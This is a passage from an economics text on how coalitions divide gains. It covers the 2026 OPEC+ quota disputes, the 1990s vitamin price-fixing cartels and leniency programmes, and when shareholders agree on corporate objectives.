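The ministers of OPEC+ met by video on 29 November 2026 and were due to use the assessments to help set targets for the next year. Iraq objected that the assessors' figure for its capacity, 4.9 million barrels a day, was too low, and Kazakhstan made the same complaint about its own figure (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Delegates described the talks as complicated and difficult. The group's statement departed from its earlier practice by listing no quotas for 2027.

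According to TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027*, the ministers endorsed the review's results as a reference for the 2027 quotas but gave some countries until the end of March to discuss them further with the consultants. They postponed a decision on output until 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit.

Iraq's demand went beyond the assessment. The next day its deputy prime minister for energy affairs said it was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, and a senior Iraqi official said Saudi Arabia had already rejected the request (Business Standard, *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash*). Iraq produced about 4.49 million barrels a day in October (Yeni Şafak, *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*), so the quota would have left it room to grow. Its oil minister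 wanted to raise capacity above 8 million barrels.

Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, gave another reason for the postponement. In Mint's *Saudi minister says OPEC not 'breaking up'*, he argued that because the region's security was uncertain, it would be "childish" to make an agreement that members don't know they can carry out. He added that they might have to postpone the decision again in June. Both explanations are probably partly right. Iraq's objection was a reason not to settle the division, and the war made it easier to leave the matter open.

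The war also makes 2026 a poor year for measuring the cartel's effect on prices. It began in late February and disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. In November, according to Russia's deputy prime minister, about 4 million barrels a day of Gulf oil and petroleum products, roughly 4% of world demand, were still not reaching the market. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reported that, according to seven OPEC+ countries, shipping and insurance costs exceeded a third of the cargo's value.

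Oil rose above $100 a barrel during the year, even though those seven countries and the United Arab Emirates were relaxing their production limits. By September the seven had fully reversed two rounds of cuts, according to Mint. The war caused most of the rise. Prices had begun to ease by November, as Gulf exports recovered and traders worried about a surplus in 2027. Quotas restrict output more when oil is plentiful, so the way they are divided among members would matter more in a surplus.

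### What happens without a quota

It is uncertain what happens if OPEC+ members fail to agree. In June 2026 ministers agreed to keep the overall production level until the end of the year, TASS reported. Taken literally, this means the limits would then lapse and every country could pump as much as it liked. Something like this happened in 2020. Russia refused a deeper cut that March, the existing limits expired at the end of the month, and Saudi Arabia sharply raised its output. Prices, which the pandemic had already pushed down, collapsed. Within weeks the members agreed on a much larger cut than the one Russia had refused.

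The members avoided that result in November 2026. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that the existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027, although the official statement did not list them. In practice, the old targets carry over when the members can't agree on new ones. The delegates' assurance does not cover April and May, and the next decision is due in June.

A veto's effect on buyers depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If the old limits lapse, blocking an agreement puts more oil on the market and lowers the price. If they continue, blocking a new agreement may keep an old cut in force. This matters for the third set of cuts, which dates from 2022 and originally came to 2 million barrels a day. It was still in place in November 2026, and the meeting did not settle when that oil would return, according to Business Today's *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil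 output decision as Iraq challenges production review*. The Red Line partners' vetoes had a similar effect when they left Iraq's fields idle.

### Leaving the cartel

A member can veto an agreement but can't force the others to give it a larger share. A member that wants to produce more can ignore its quota or leave. Angola left in 2024 after a clash over its quota. The United Arab Emirates, which had wanted a higher quota for years, left both OPEC and OPEC+ in May 2026. Under Article 8 of the Statute, notice of withdrawal takes effect only at the start of the next calendar year. Based on the date in news reports, the Emirates' exit did not follow that timetable.

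In the example, a member that leaves and returns to 3 million barrels a day earns $190.5 million if the other nine keep cutting, compared with $175.5 million if it stays. If its departure breaks up the cartel, it earns only $150 million. If it cares only about average profit, it should leave when it thinks the chance of a breakup is below about 37%. The remaining members still profit from their cuts if there are at least four of them, but each departure makes the price increase smaller.

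Each exit that brings more oil to market benefits oil buyers and hurts the people whom climate change harms. Some outsiders can also encourage a member to leave. Reuters reported that the United States had pressed Iraq and Venezuela to leave OPEC, though the Iraqi oil ministry denied that any country had pressured Iraq.

Iraqi officials disagreed about the benefits of membership. Outlook India's *Iraq Denies OPEC Exit Plan Amid Saudi Arabia Quota Dispute* describes one group that thought production limits kept Iraq from using its growing capacity and earning as much as it could. Others, in the oil ministry and the state oil marketing company, thought that joint limits supported the price and that membership gave Iraq influence over policy. Three people told Reuters on 30 November that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. The ministry denied it the same day, and *Iraq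 Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reported the denial on 2 December. Prince Abdulaziz doubted that Iraq would leave, since it had been the first to ask for more time to discuss the capacity review.

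## The vitamin cartel and leniency for the first member to confess

OPEC's members are governments, so they can announce their quotas to the press. Private companies that agree on prices break the law in most countries, so they have to hide it. Their agreement therefore depends on every member keeping it secret as well as following it. In the 1990s, the world's main vitamin producers kept up such an agreement in secret for almost ten years, until one of them told the authorities.

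### A market frozen at 1988

Three European companies dominated the sale of bulk vitamins, which go into animal feed, food and pills. Switzerland's Hoffmann-La Roche ("Roche") had 40 to 50% of the world market, Germany's BASF had 20 to 30%, and France's Rhône-Poulenc had 5 to 15%. The fullest account of their agreements is the European Commission's decision to fine them under European competition law, *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003).

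Competition had pushed down the prices of vitamins A and E in the late 1980s. In September 1989 executives of Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc met in Zurich for two days. On the first day, marketing managers estimated the size of the world market and divided it according to each company's 1988 sales. On the second day, the division heads joined them to approve the shares. According to Rhône-Poulenc, Roche was satisfied with its half of the market, BASF wanted more than its 30%, and Rhône-Poulenc would have liked more than its 15% but realised it wouldn't get it. BASF and Rhône-Poulenc still preferred frozen shares to further price cuts. Under the companies' maxim of "price before volume", each could sell more as the market grew, but never at a partner's expense.

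No court would enforce such a contract, so every producer had to consent to it. The Japanese company Eisai, which Roche blamed for driving down the price of vitamin E, agreed to join on condition that the members exchanged their sales figures. After a meeting in Japan in January 1991, it accepted a quota of 11%. Similar agreements followed for other products. The Commission found cartels in twelve products and thirteen companies that had joined at least one.

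### How the members checked one another

The vitamin producers drew up an annual "budget" to stop members from exceeding their quotas, as OPEC members often do. Late each summer they forecast demand for the next year and converted each company's percentage into tonnes for the world, each region and each country. Managers then exchanged sales figures every month. If a company was ahead of its quota, it had to slow down so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others to make up for their lost sales.

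Roche and BASF made side payments to Rhône-Poulenc by buying vitamin E from it in 1996 and 1997. Demand for vitamin E for human use had grown quickly in 1994, and Rhône-Poulenc, which sold only to the feed industry, risked falling below its 16% share of the whole market. Roche and BASF promised to buy from it if it did. The Commission said the cartel closely copied a single company's financial controls.

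The members usually raised prices in steps of 5%. One company, most often Roche, announced the increase in a trade journal or to its main customers, and the others followed. If anyone asked, they could say that smaller firms were following the market leader. The French authorities inspected Rhône-Poulenc's vitamin business in January 1993, after local companies complained that prices had risen together, and found nothing. Takeda, a Japanese producer, marked some of its minutes "Destroy after reading" but evidently kept copies, which it later gave to the Commission.

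### Who paid

Between 1990 and 1998, the average price of vitamin A in Europe rose 40%, from 38.80 to 54.50 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) per kilogram, and that of vitamin E rose 67%. Roche argued that currency movements, limited capacity and growing demand would have raised prices substantially anyway. The Commission replied that the companies had agreed on target prices and then reached higher ones, and that Roche had not shown another cause. The Commission did not calculate what prices would have been without the cartel.

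About 70% of vitamins A and E went into animal feed, so farmers paid part of the price increase and presumably passed some of it on to people who bought meat, milk and eggs. Coca-Cola, which needed more than 1,000 tonnes of vitamin C a year, negotiated with producers who had already agreed how to share its business. The Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999) put the affected sales in the United States at more than $5 billion.

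Some of the cartel's victims also competed with its members. Roche and BASF made premixes, ready-made vitamin blends for feed manufacturers, and sold pure vitamins to independent premix makers. The Japanese producer Daiichi told the Commission that high vitamin prices squeezed the independents and would in time drive the smaller ones out of business. Daiichi made no premixes and needed the independents as customers, which gave it a reason to protect them. In November 1997 it opposed raising the price of vitamin B5 from 42 to 46 marks per kilogram. But Daiichi thought that Roche and BASF could go ahead without it, and they did announce increases in 1998. The increases failed because customers resisted and could buy a much cheaper form of the vitamin elsewhere.

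### Why some of the agreements collapsed

The cartels for different vitamins had many of the same members and used much the same methods, yet some lasted far longer than others:

| Product | Members | Period | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins A and E | Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc; Eisai (E only) | 1989–1999 | US investigation |
| Vitamin B5 | Roche, BASF, Daiichi | 1991–1999 | US investigation |
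| Vitamin B2 | Roche, BASF, Takeda | 1991–1995 | New competitor; Takeda's extra sales |
| Vitamin B1 | Roche, BASF, Takeda | 1991–1994 | Chinese competition |
| Vitamin B6 | Roche, Takeda, Daiichi | 1991–1994 | Chinese competition |
| Folic acid | Roche, Takeda, Kongo, Sumika | 1991–1994 | Chinese competition |

High prices attract producers outside the cartel. Roche estimated that Chinese companies had 3% of the world market for vitamin B6 in 1989 and, briefly, about 48% in 1993. Roche and BASF also discovered that the American company Coors could produce far more vitamin B2 than they had thought. To keep that vitamin off the market, Roche contracted to buy 115 tonnes from Coors in 1993, half of Coors's capacity. BASF then took 43 tonnes from Roche, so that the two split the purchase in proportion to their quotas. The arrangement worked until Coors sold its plant to Archer Daniels Midland,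 a larger American company, whose share of the European market rose from 2% to 9%.

Takeda also wanted to sell more vitamin B2 than its partners would allow. In March 1995 they confronted it with Japanese trade statistics suggesting that it had sold 580 tonnes, against a limit of 420. Roche ended the B2 agreement later that year. Buyers benefited from the quarrel, though Takeda had only been trying to increase its own sales.

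### The confession

In 1997 the Department of Justice questioned Kuno Sommer, Roche's head of vitamin marketing, and he lied to protect the cartel. When newspapers reported late that year that a grand jury was investigating the industry, the three European companies stopped meeting as a group. Rhône-Poulenc says that one of its executives visited BASF and Roche on 22 December to end the agreements. But within weeks, senior managers at all three had decided to continue more discreetly. They exchanged monthly sales figures from their homes until at least February 1999.

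By then Rhône-Poulenc could see that prosecutions were coming, so it applied to the American leniency programme. A company that reports its own cartel can escape punishment under the programme, but usually only if it is the first. A senior official in the Department of Justice's antitrust division said that Rhône-Poulenc had given his staff what they needed to break the conspiracy. On 20 May 1999 Roche agreed to plead guilty and pay $500 million, then the largest criminal fine the Department had ever obtained, and BASF agreed to pay $225 million. Sommer accepted four months in prison. In September Takeda, Eisai and Daiichi agreed to pay $137 million between them. The next year three former BASF executives and another from Roche agreed to serve time in American prisons, according to the Department's *Four Foreign Executives of Leading European Vitamin Firms Agree to Plead Guilty* (2000).

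In Europe the companies raced to confess. Roche and BASF wrote to the Commission on 4 and 6 May 1999 to offer cooperation, but sent no evidence. Rhône-Poulenc made contact on 12 May and handed over a written account a week later, so the Commission treated it as the first to confess to the cartels in vitamins A and E. Roche and BASF were first with decisive evidence on six other products, but the Commission's rules denied full immunity to companies that had instigated a cartel. The fines it announced in 2001 were as follows (Rhône-Poulenc had become part of Aventis by then):

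| Company | Fine (million euros) | Reduction for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Roche | 462.0 | 50% |
| BASF | 296.2 | 50% |
| Takeda | 37.1 | 35% |
| Daiichi | 23.4 | 35% |
| Eisai | 13.2 | 30% |
| Merck | 9.2 | 15% |
| Solvay | 9.1 | 35% |
| Aventis | 5.0 | 100% for A and E, 10% for D3 |

The fines totaled a record €855 million, according to DW's *Record Fines for Vitamin Cartels* (2001). In 2006 the European Court of First Instance lowered BASF's fine to €236.8 million and Daiichi's to €18 million (*The CFI Reduces the Fines Imposed on BASF to 236.845 Million Euros*, 2006). One of its reasons was that the Commission had not proved that BASF led or instigated some of the cartels.

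Aventis had been in the vitamin A and E cartels for nine years, but it confessed first and was not fined for them. Under the Commission's method, it would otherwise have owed about €108 million. It paid only for its part in the vitamin D3 cartel. The German company Merck had left the vitamin C cartel in 1995 and asked for a reduction because it had stopped on its own initiative. The Commission refused because Merck had not stopped in response to an investigation. A member that leaves a cartel quietly can therefore still be fined.

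### Other cartels

*Price-Fixing Overcharges* (Connor, 2014) collects 2,041 estimates of how far cartels have raised prices, from more than 700 studies. The median overcharge is 23%, so a buyer who would have paid $100 paid $123. The average is higher, about 49%, because a minority of the estimates are very large.

In *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (2015), Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni criticised the data behind an earlier edition. The estimates come from different methods and contexts, include extreme values and may reflect publication bias, since large overcharges make more interesting studies. After correcting for these problems, they put both the average and the median overcharge at about 16%. These corrections cannot account for undiscovered cartels, which may have charged more or less than the known ones.

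These percentages allow a rough estimate of the vitamin producers' gains. If the producers overcharged by 23%, buyers paid about $935 million extra on the $5 billion of sales in the American case. At 16%, they paid about $690 million extra. The five companies' American fines totaled $862 million, which is between the two estimates. A fine that only equals the gain can't deter a company that expects to get away with price fixing, although many buyers also sued for damages.

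*What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review of earlier research by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, reports that cartels last about five years on average, but that many break up within a year and some survive for decades. The twelve vitamin cartels also averaged a little over five years, with a range from two and a half to nine and a half. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels have to cope not only with cheating but also with new competitors and with changes in demand that upset the original bargain.

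*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) follows modern international cartels and separates those that the authorities ended from those that fell apart by themselves. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to break up, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were much less likely to. The vitamin A and E cartel had such a plan. Side payments therefore help a coalition keep an agreement as well as reach one, which harms its customers.

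### Why a member might confess

Leniency lets outsiders create a conflict of interest between members who otherwise all gain from silence. Suppose two firms run a cartel, and each will gain 10 if neither confesses. The authorities discover the cartel by themselves with probability 0.2, in which case each firm pays a fine of 20. A confession ends the cartel before it earns anything more. The first firm to confess pays nothing, the other pays 20, and if both try to confess, each has an even chance of being first. One firm's average payoff then depends on what the other does:

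| | Other firm stays silent | Other firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 6 | −20 |
| Confess | 0 | −10 |

If the other firm stays silent, staying silent too yields an expected 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, which is more than the 0 from confessing. If the other firm confesses, it is better to confess too. Each firm wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would be certain to pay the fine of 20, so neither would have a reason to confess.

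Let p be the probability of discovery and q the probability that one firm assigns to the other's silence. It stays silent if

(10 − 20p)q − 20(1 − q) > −10(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1/(2(1 − p))

With p = 0.2, silence is the better choice for a firm only if it is more than 62.5% sure that its partner will also stay silent. With p = 0.4, it has to be more than 83% sure. Once p exceeds one half, confessing is better whatever the partner does. At p = 0.6, for example, silence yields −2 even if the partner also stays silent.

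This helps explain why the vitamin producers began to confess when they did. The French inspections had found nothing, so silence seemed safe. After the grand jury began its work, each company had to consider how likely the authorities were to find the evidence and whether a partner would hand it over first. The risk that a partner will confess is greater in a larger cartel. If each member is 90% likely to stay silent, the chance that all of a company's partners do is 90% in a cartel of two and 73% in a cartel of four.

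The fine of 20 in the example is twice the gain, and American law allows a fine of up to twice what the offenders gained. At p = 0.2 the expected fine is 4, so a cartel whose members trust one another is still worth joining. Leniency can make joining more attractive, because a firm may plan to collect the profits for years and then confess when an investigation looks serious.

### Whether leniency deters cartels

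Nobody can count the cartels that never formed or that remain secret, so researchers have to infer deterrence from the cartels that authorities discover. Miller (2009) did this in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using twenty years of American cases from before and after the leniency programme became more generous in 1993. If leniency works, discoveries should jump at first, as existing cartels confess, and then fall below their old level, because fewer new ones form. The cases followed this pattern. Miller's model implies that leniency cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. These figures depend on the model, since other changes in enforcement could produce a similar pattern.

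Evidence from Europe is weaker. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) found that the 1996 European programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found little evidence that it made cartels less stable.

Leniency helps authorities find cartels. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017. All but two of the investigations began with a company seeking immunity. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications.

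### Fewer confessions

Lapenta also reports that leniency applications in 51 jurisdictions fell by 65% between 2015 and 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic explains only part of this, since the average was already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015. Applications then rose by 12%, 23% and 58% in the three years to 2023 and fell by 20% in 2024, according to the OECD's *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*, which leaves out applications in the United States. Together, the OECD's yearly changes imply that the 2024 figure was a little over a third below that of 2015.

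Lapenta considers it too optimistic to attribute the fall in confessions to cartels becoming rarer, because some European and American studies suggest that a large and fairly stable proportion of cartels remains undetected. Leniency programmes may also have a life cycle, in which applications tend to rise as companies and their lawyers learn how a programme works and to decline once it is more than about two decades old.

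Another explanation is that leniency weakened the threat of detection it depends on. Authorities that receive plenty of confessions may spend less on finding cartels on their own, which lowers p in the example. At p = 0.2 a firm needs to be 62.5% sure that its partner will stay silent, but at p = 0.05 it needs to be only about 53% sure.

Damages claims may also affect whether firms confess. In many countries, a company that escapes the fine must still compensate its customers, who can use the authority's decision as evidence. Suppose each firm in the example must pay 5 in damages whenever the cartel comes to light, whether or not it confessed. Silence then yields 5 if the other firm stays silent and −25 if it confesses, while confession yields −5 and −15 in the same two cases. A firm now stays silent if it is more than 50% sure that the other will, down from 62.5% without damages. Damages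 therefore make the cartel less profitable, but they also make its members less likely to confess.

Business at OECD, which represents companies, lists damages claims among the reasons for the decline, along with the cost of applying in many countries whose rules differ. The evidence on damages claims is mixed. *Declining Trend in Leniency* (2024), a column by OECD staff in PYMNTS, notes that applications fell faster in several places that had recently made it easier to sue, but fell just as sharply in the United States, where customers have long been able to sue. It also cites a paper from Italy that finds the link far from clear.

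The threat of prison gives an executive a strong reason to persuade his company to confess, but it also gives members a reason to hide the cartel more carefully and guard against defectors.

Companies still confess when the stakes are high. JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* reports that all three British cartel cases in 2025, and two of the European Commission's three, began with a company seeking immunity or leniency. One applicant, a member of a car battery cartel, avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion. But some authorities no longer rely on members to come forward. The ACCC's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) describes how Australia's competition authority responded to a drop in leniency applications in 2020–21 by developing its own methods of finding cartels. In the example, better detection raises p, so the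 members need more trust in one another to stay silent.

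## Shareholders who agree on profit

The vitamin producers needed monthly sales reports and compensating purchases to keep to a plan that benefited them all. The shareholders of a single company have an easier task, because the company collects the profit and divides it in proportion to their shares. Their final goals can differ widely. One may be saving for old age, another may want a boat this summer, and a third may give everything to a church. Under certain conditions, they will all want the company to make as much profit as it can.

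### Why patient and impatient owners agree

Suppose a company has two owners with half the shares each. It can start a project that costs 100 now and pays 121 in a year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10% interest. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into it at the going rate of interest, so 121 in a year is worth 110 today. After the cost, the project is worth

121/1.10 − 100 = 10

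Each owner pays 50 now and receives 60.50 in a year. The patient owner wants as much as possible to spend next year. Her 50 would have grown to 55 in the bank, so the project leaves her 5.50 better off. The impatient owner wants to spend everything today. He pays his 50 and borrows 55, which gives him 5 more to spend now, and next year his 60.50 repays the loan with interest. Both owners therefore vote for the project.

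The same reasoning covers any taste in between. An owner whose income has a total present value of W can afford any spending now (c<sub>0</sub>) and next year (c<sub>1</sub>) that satisfies

c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) = W

where r is the interest rate. A project with present value V raises the W of an owner with share s by sV, which lets him spend more now, more later or more at both times. Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem, after the American economist Irving Fisher, because it separates the choice of an investment from the choice of when to spend the proceeds.

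Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, imagined a landowner who could farm, plant a forest or dig a mine. At 5% interest, the farm was worth $9,000, the forest $8,820 and the mine $9,110. The mine would pay $2,000 in its first year, $200 less each year after, and nothing after ten years. An owner who wants a steady income should still choose the mine, because by lending out most of the early receipts he can draw $455.50 a year forever, compared with $450 from the farm. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of little income at first and more later can copy that too, and eventually receive $516 a year instead of the forest's $500.

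The best use depends on the interest rate. At 3%, the forest would be worth about $15,400, the farm $15,000 and the mine about $9,800. But all owners face the same rate, so they would all switch from the mine to the forest. A majority vote, a board of directors and a unanimity rule would therefore lead to the same decision.

### A cost to the neighbours

Now suppose the project pollutes a stream and costs the people who live beside it 50. Each owner is still 5 better off in today's money, so neither vote changes. The owners and neighbours together lose 40.

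Zierhut and Hara (2025) write in *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of research on when owners agree, that "shareholder unanimity is not a welfare standard." A manager who looks for a plan that suits every owner has a different goal from a planner who looks for one that suits society, unless everyone in society owns shares.

Owners can also agree to spend too little on preventing harm when others bear some of the losses. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, studied this problem in large firms that create risks for their workers and customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company 30 and its workers and customers 100. A safety system that removes the risk costs 8. It would save the owners an expected 3, so they unanimously reject it, although it would save owners, workers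 and customers an expected 13 in total. Magill and colleagues suggest instructing firms to maximise the total welfare of shareholders, workers and consumers instead of shareholder value alone.

### When owners want different plans

The separation theorem assumes that everyone can borrow and lend at the same rate. Suppose instead that the impatient owner has to pay 25% to borrow, while the patient one earns 5% on her savings. At his rate the project is worth 121/1.25 − 100 = −3.2, and at hers about 15.2. He would vote against it, but she would pay up to 7.6 for his half of the company, which would give him money to spend today and leave the project with an owner who wants it. *Net Present Value Maximization and Imperfections in the Loan Market* goes further and argues that differences between borrowing and lending rates don't really affect whether shareholders agree, as long as investors are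 sufficiently competitive.

Shareholders disagree more seriously when there is no market for risk. Suppose a company can make umbrellas, which earn 120 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, or sun hats, which earn 100 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one. A farmer who needs money in dry summers owns half the company. If investors can trade contracts at 0.50 each, some paying 1 in a wet summer and others paying 1 in a dry one, she should vote for umbrellas. She can sell her 60 of wet-summer earnings in advance for 30 and use that to buy a payment of 60 in a dry summer. Sun hats would have earned her only 50.

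Without those contracts, umbrellas earn her nothing in the summers when she needs money, so she may well prefer hats. Her partner, a hotel keeper who loses guests when it rains, wants umbrellas. They can't settle this by choosing the more profitable plan, because profit depends on the market price of future earnings, and nobody trades claims to money paid only in wet summers.

Owners agree again if traded assets can reproduce the earnings of every plan the company might choose, a condition that economists call spanning. Zierhut and Hara show that if a company maximises profit under spanning, then once the owners have paid for the inputs and finished trading shares, none of them would choose a different output, even with the power to impose it on the others.

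Where spanning fails, side payments can produce a weaker kind of agreement. The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that the firm should add up its owners' private valuations of each plan, weighted by their shares:

V(plan) = θ<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + θ<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is owner i's share and v<sub>i</sub> is what the whole plan is worth to owner i. Suppose the farmer values umbrellas at 30 and hats at 70, while the hotel keeper values them at 90 and 20. With equal shares, the weighted sum is 60 for umbrellas and 45 for hats. If the firm chooses umbrellas, the farmer loses 20 and the hotel keeper gains 35, so the hotel keeper can compensate the farmer. The formula resembles the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with shareholdings as the weights, so a person who owns no shares has a weight of zero.

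### Owners who are also customers or neighbours

The theorem also assumes that the company is too small to affect prices. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, proved that owners want maximum profit if each firm is negligible relative to the economy, even when some markets are missing. Zierhut and Hara think the result rests on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that each production plan leads to only one set of prices. They also quote Hart's caution that owners who all want the highest market value may disagree about which plan would achieve it. According to their survey, DeAngelo (1981), in *Competition and Unanimity*, seems to have been the first to see that owners agree even before trading opens if spanning holds and the firm's costs rise in proportion to its output.

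Shareholders of a company that can influence prices disagree about what it should charge because some of them buy its products. Suppose a shareholder of a car maker owns a fraction s of its shares and buys a fraction b of its cars. If the company raises the price by 1 and still sells Q cars, he gains sQ as a shareholder and loses bQ as a customer, so he favours the increase if s is larger than b. A taxi company that buys many of the cars but owns few shares would vote against the increase, and a retired investor who doesn't drive would vote for it.

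Customers who own no shares lose in every case, and they depend on enough owners also being heavy buyers. Zierhut and Hara cite a result from the economists Egbert and Hildegard Dierker that owners take the whole effect of a price change into account if every consumer is an owner and side payments are possible. If only some consumers are owners, those owners benefit from manipulating prices at the expense of the rest.

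Owners may also bear the harm through other companies they own. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, argued that investors with diversified portfolios want to maximise the total value of their holdings, so they want each company to consider its effects on the others. If the polluted stream in the example belongs to a fishing company, which loses the 50, an investor votes against the project when her share in the fishing company is more than a fifth of her share in the polluter. Diversified ownership therefore gives some protection to other companies on the stock market, but none to families who swim in the stream.

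### Funds that own competing companies

Large investment funds often own shares in several competing companies, which economists call common ownership. Hansen and Lott's reasoning then works against customers, because one company's price cut is a loss to its rivals. Suppose two airlines fly the same route. If the first raises its fares, it loses passengers to the second, so its profit falls by 6 and its rival's rises by 9. An investor who owns shares only in the first airline opposes the increase, but a fund with equal stakes in both gains from it. Any fund that owns both gains if its stake in the second airline is more than two thirds of its stake in the first.

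Vravosinos concludes in *Corporate control under common ownership* that, in general, a manager who serves such owners will not maximise her own firm's profit. The airlines' managers would not need to meet in Zurich to divide up the market. Hart and Zingales (2017) warn in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that managers may be able to exploit joint monopoly power without any formal or informal agreement, which would leave antitrust law powerless. Offering leniency to the first cartel member to confess would not help either, because there would be no conspiracy to report.

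The best-known evidence comes from American air fares. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, found that fares rose on routes where overlap between the competing airlines' owners increased. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Some of investors' reasons for choosing shares may also affect fares, so the paper also checked the result using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The merger increased the overlap on some routes more than on others, and it had little to do with conditions on any one route.

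Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The usual index of common ownership combines who owns and controls each airline with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the index's link with fares came from the passenger shares rather than from ownership and control. This is a serious objection because fares and passenger shares affect each other whoever owns the airlines.

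One way a fund that owns a small part of an airline might influence its fares is through managers' pay. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues found that companies with more common ownership tie their managers' pay less closely to performance, and managers with weaker incentives may compete less hard. Azar and Vives (2018) list both bold proposals for remedies and calls for caution. Common ownership clearly gives investors a reason to want higher prices, but the airline studies don't establish whether companies act on it.

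### Owners with moral concerns

Shareholders may also care about the neighbours. In Hart and Zingales's model, each owner gives some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the damage a decision does to other people. She feels responsible for a part of the damage equal to her share of the company. Her share therefore multiplies both the profit she gives up and the damage she counts, so it cancels out, and she votes against a harmful project if

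λ > extra profit/damage

In the polluted stream example, the threshold is 10/50 = 0.2. Owners who weigh a neighbour's loss at more than 0.2 times an equal loss of their own vote against the project, regardless of how many shares they hold.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as possible within the rules of society and leave good causes to individuals. Hart and Zingales agree in cases like charitable giving, where owners can do as much good with the money as the company could. But the owners of the polluting company would have only 10 to give the neighbours, who have lost 50. Hart and Zingales add that governments can't be relied on to prevent every such harm.

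Stronger competition can reduce the profit that owners give up to avoid damage. In a variant of Hart and Zingales's model, suppose a company makes 10 units at a cost of 7 each with a dirty process or 8 with a clean one, and the dirty process does damage of 50. At a price of 9, choosing the clean process costs the owners 10 in profit, so the threshold for λ is again 0.2. If the price falls to 7.50, the clean process loses money and the dirty one earns only 5, so owners with a λ above 0.1 prefer to close the company. Hart and Zingales point out that closing may not reduce the damage if a dirty rival takes over the company's customers.

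The voting rule matters once owners differ in their moral concerns. If only 5% of them have a λ above 0.2, the project passes easily under majority rule, but under a unanimity rule a single objector could stop it unless the others bought her out. If the company is already polluting the stream, however, pollution is the default, and the unanimity rule would let a single indifferent owner veto a clean-up.

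### Selling shares and voting

Shareholders who would vote against harm may still sell the company to someone who will cause it. Suppose a company is worth 100 if it stays clean and 150 if it pollutes. A bidder offers 120 for the shares and announces that, if he wins control, he will pay 110 to buy out everyone who refused. Each small shareholder expects that her decision won't affect the result. If the bid succeeds, she gets 120 by selling and 110 by refusing. If it fails, she can sell at 120 and buy her shares back at 100. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid.

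No one has a matching reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, since the buyer would have to pay 150 for something worth 100 afterwards. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift" of listed companies toward indifference. They think this drift is weaker than it used to be in the United States, because courts have made such two-price offers difficult and companies have adopted defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote.

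Many investors who disapprove of a company sell their shares. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, compared this with voting and found selling less effective. When concerned investors sell, the price falls and attracts investors who don't care, so if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean.

Voting works far better in their model, because an investor with a small stake has very little to lose. Each shareholder compares the whole net benefit to society, multiplied by λ, with her own loss. Cancelling the polluting project would benefit society by 40. A shareholder with a millionth of the shares would lose 0.00001, so she votes to cancel it if her λ exceeds one in four million. A shareholder with half the shares would lose 5, so she votes to cancel it only if her λ exceeds 0.125. Broccardo and colleagues therefore think small, diversified shareholders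 have better incentives on social questions than large shareholders or managers with stock options.

This conclusion is much more hopeful than the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier article because of one changed assumption. In 2017 Hart and Zingales had an owner count only her own share of the damage, because the whole damage would outweigh a small shareholder's interest in profit. In the later model she counts all of it. How real shareholders think about a vote that is very unlikely to be decisive is an open question, and the case for relying on their consciences depends heavily on the answer.

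The result also requires most investors to be at least slightly socially responsible. According to *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), the journal version of the work, voting then leads to the best outcome for society. If most investors are purely selfish, selling shares is more effective than voting, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

### How often owners can choose

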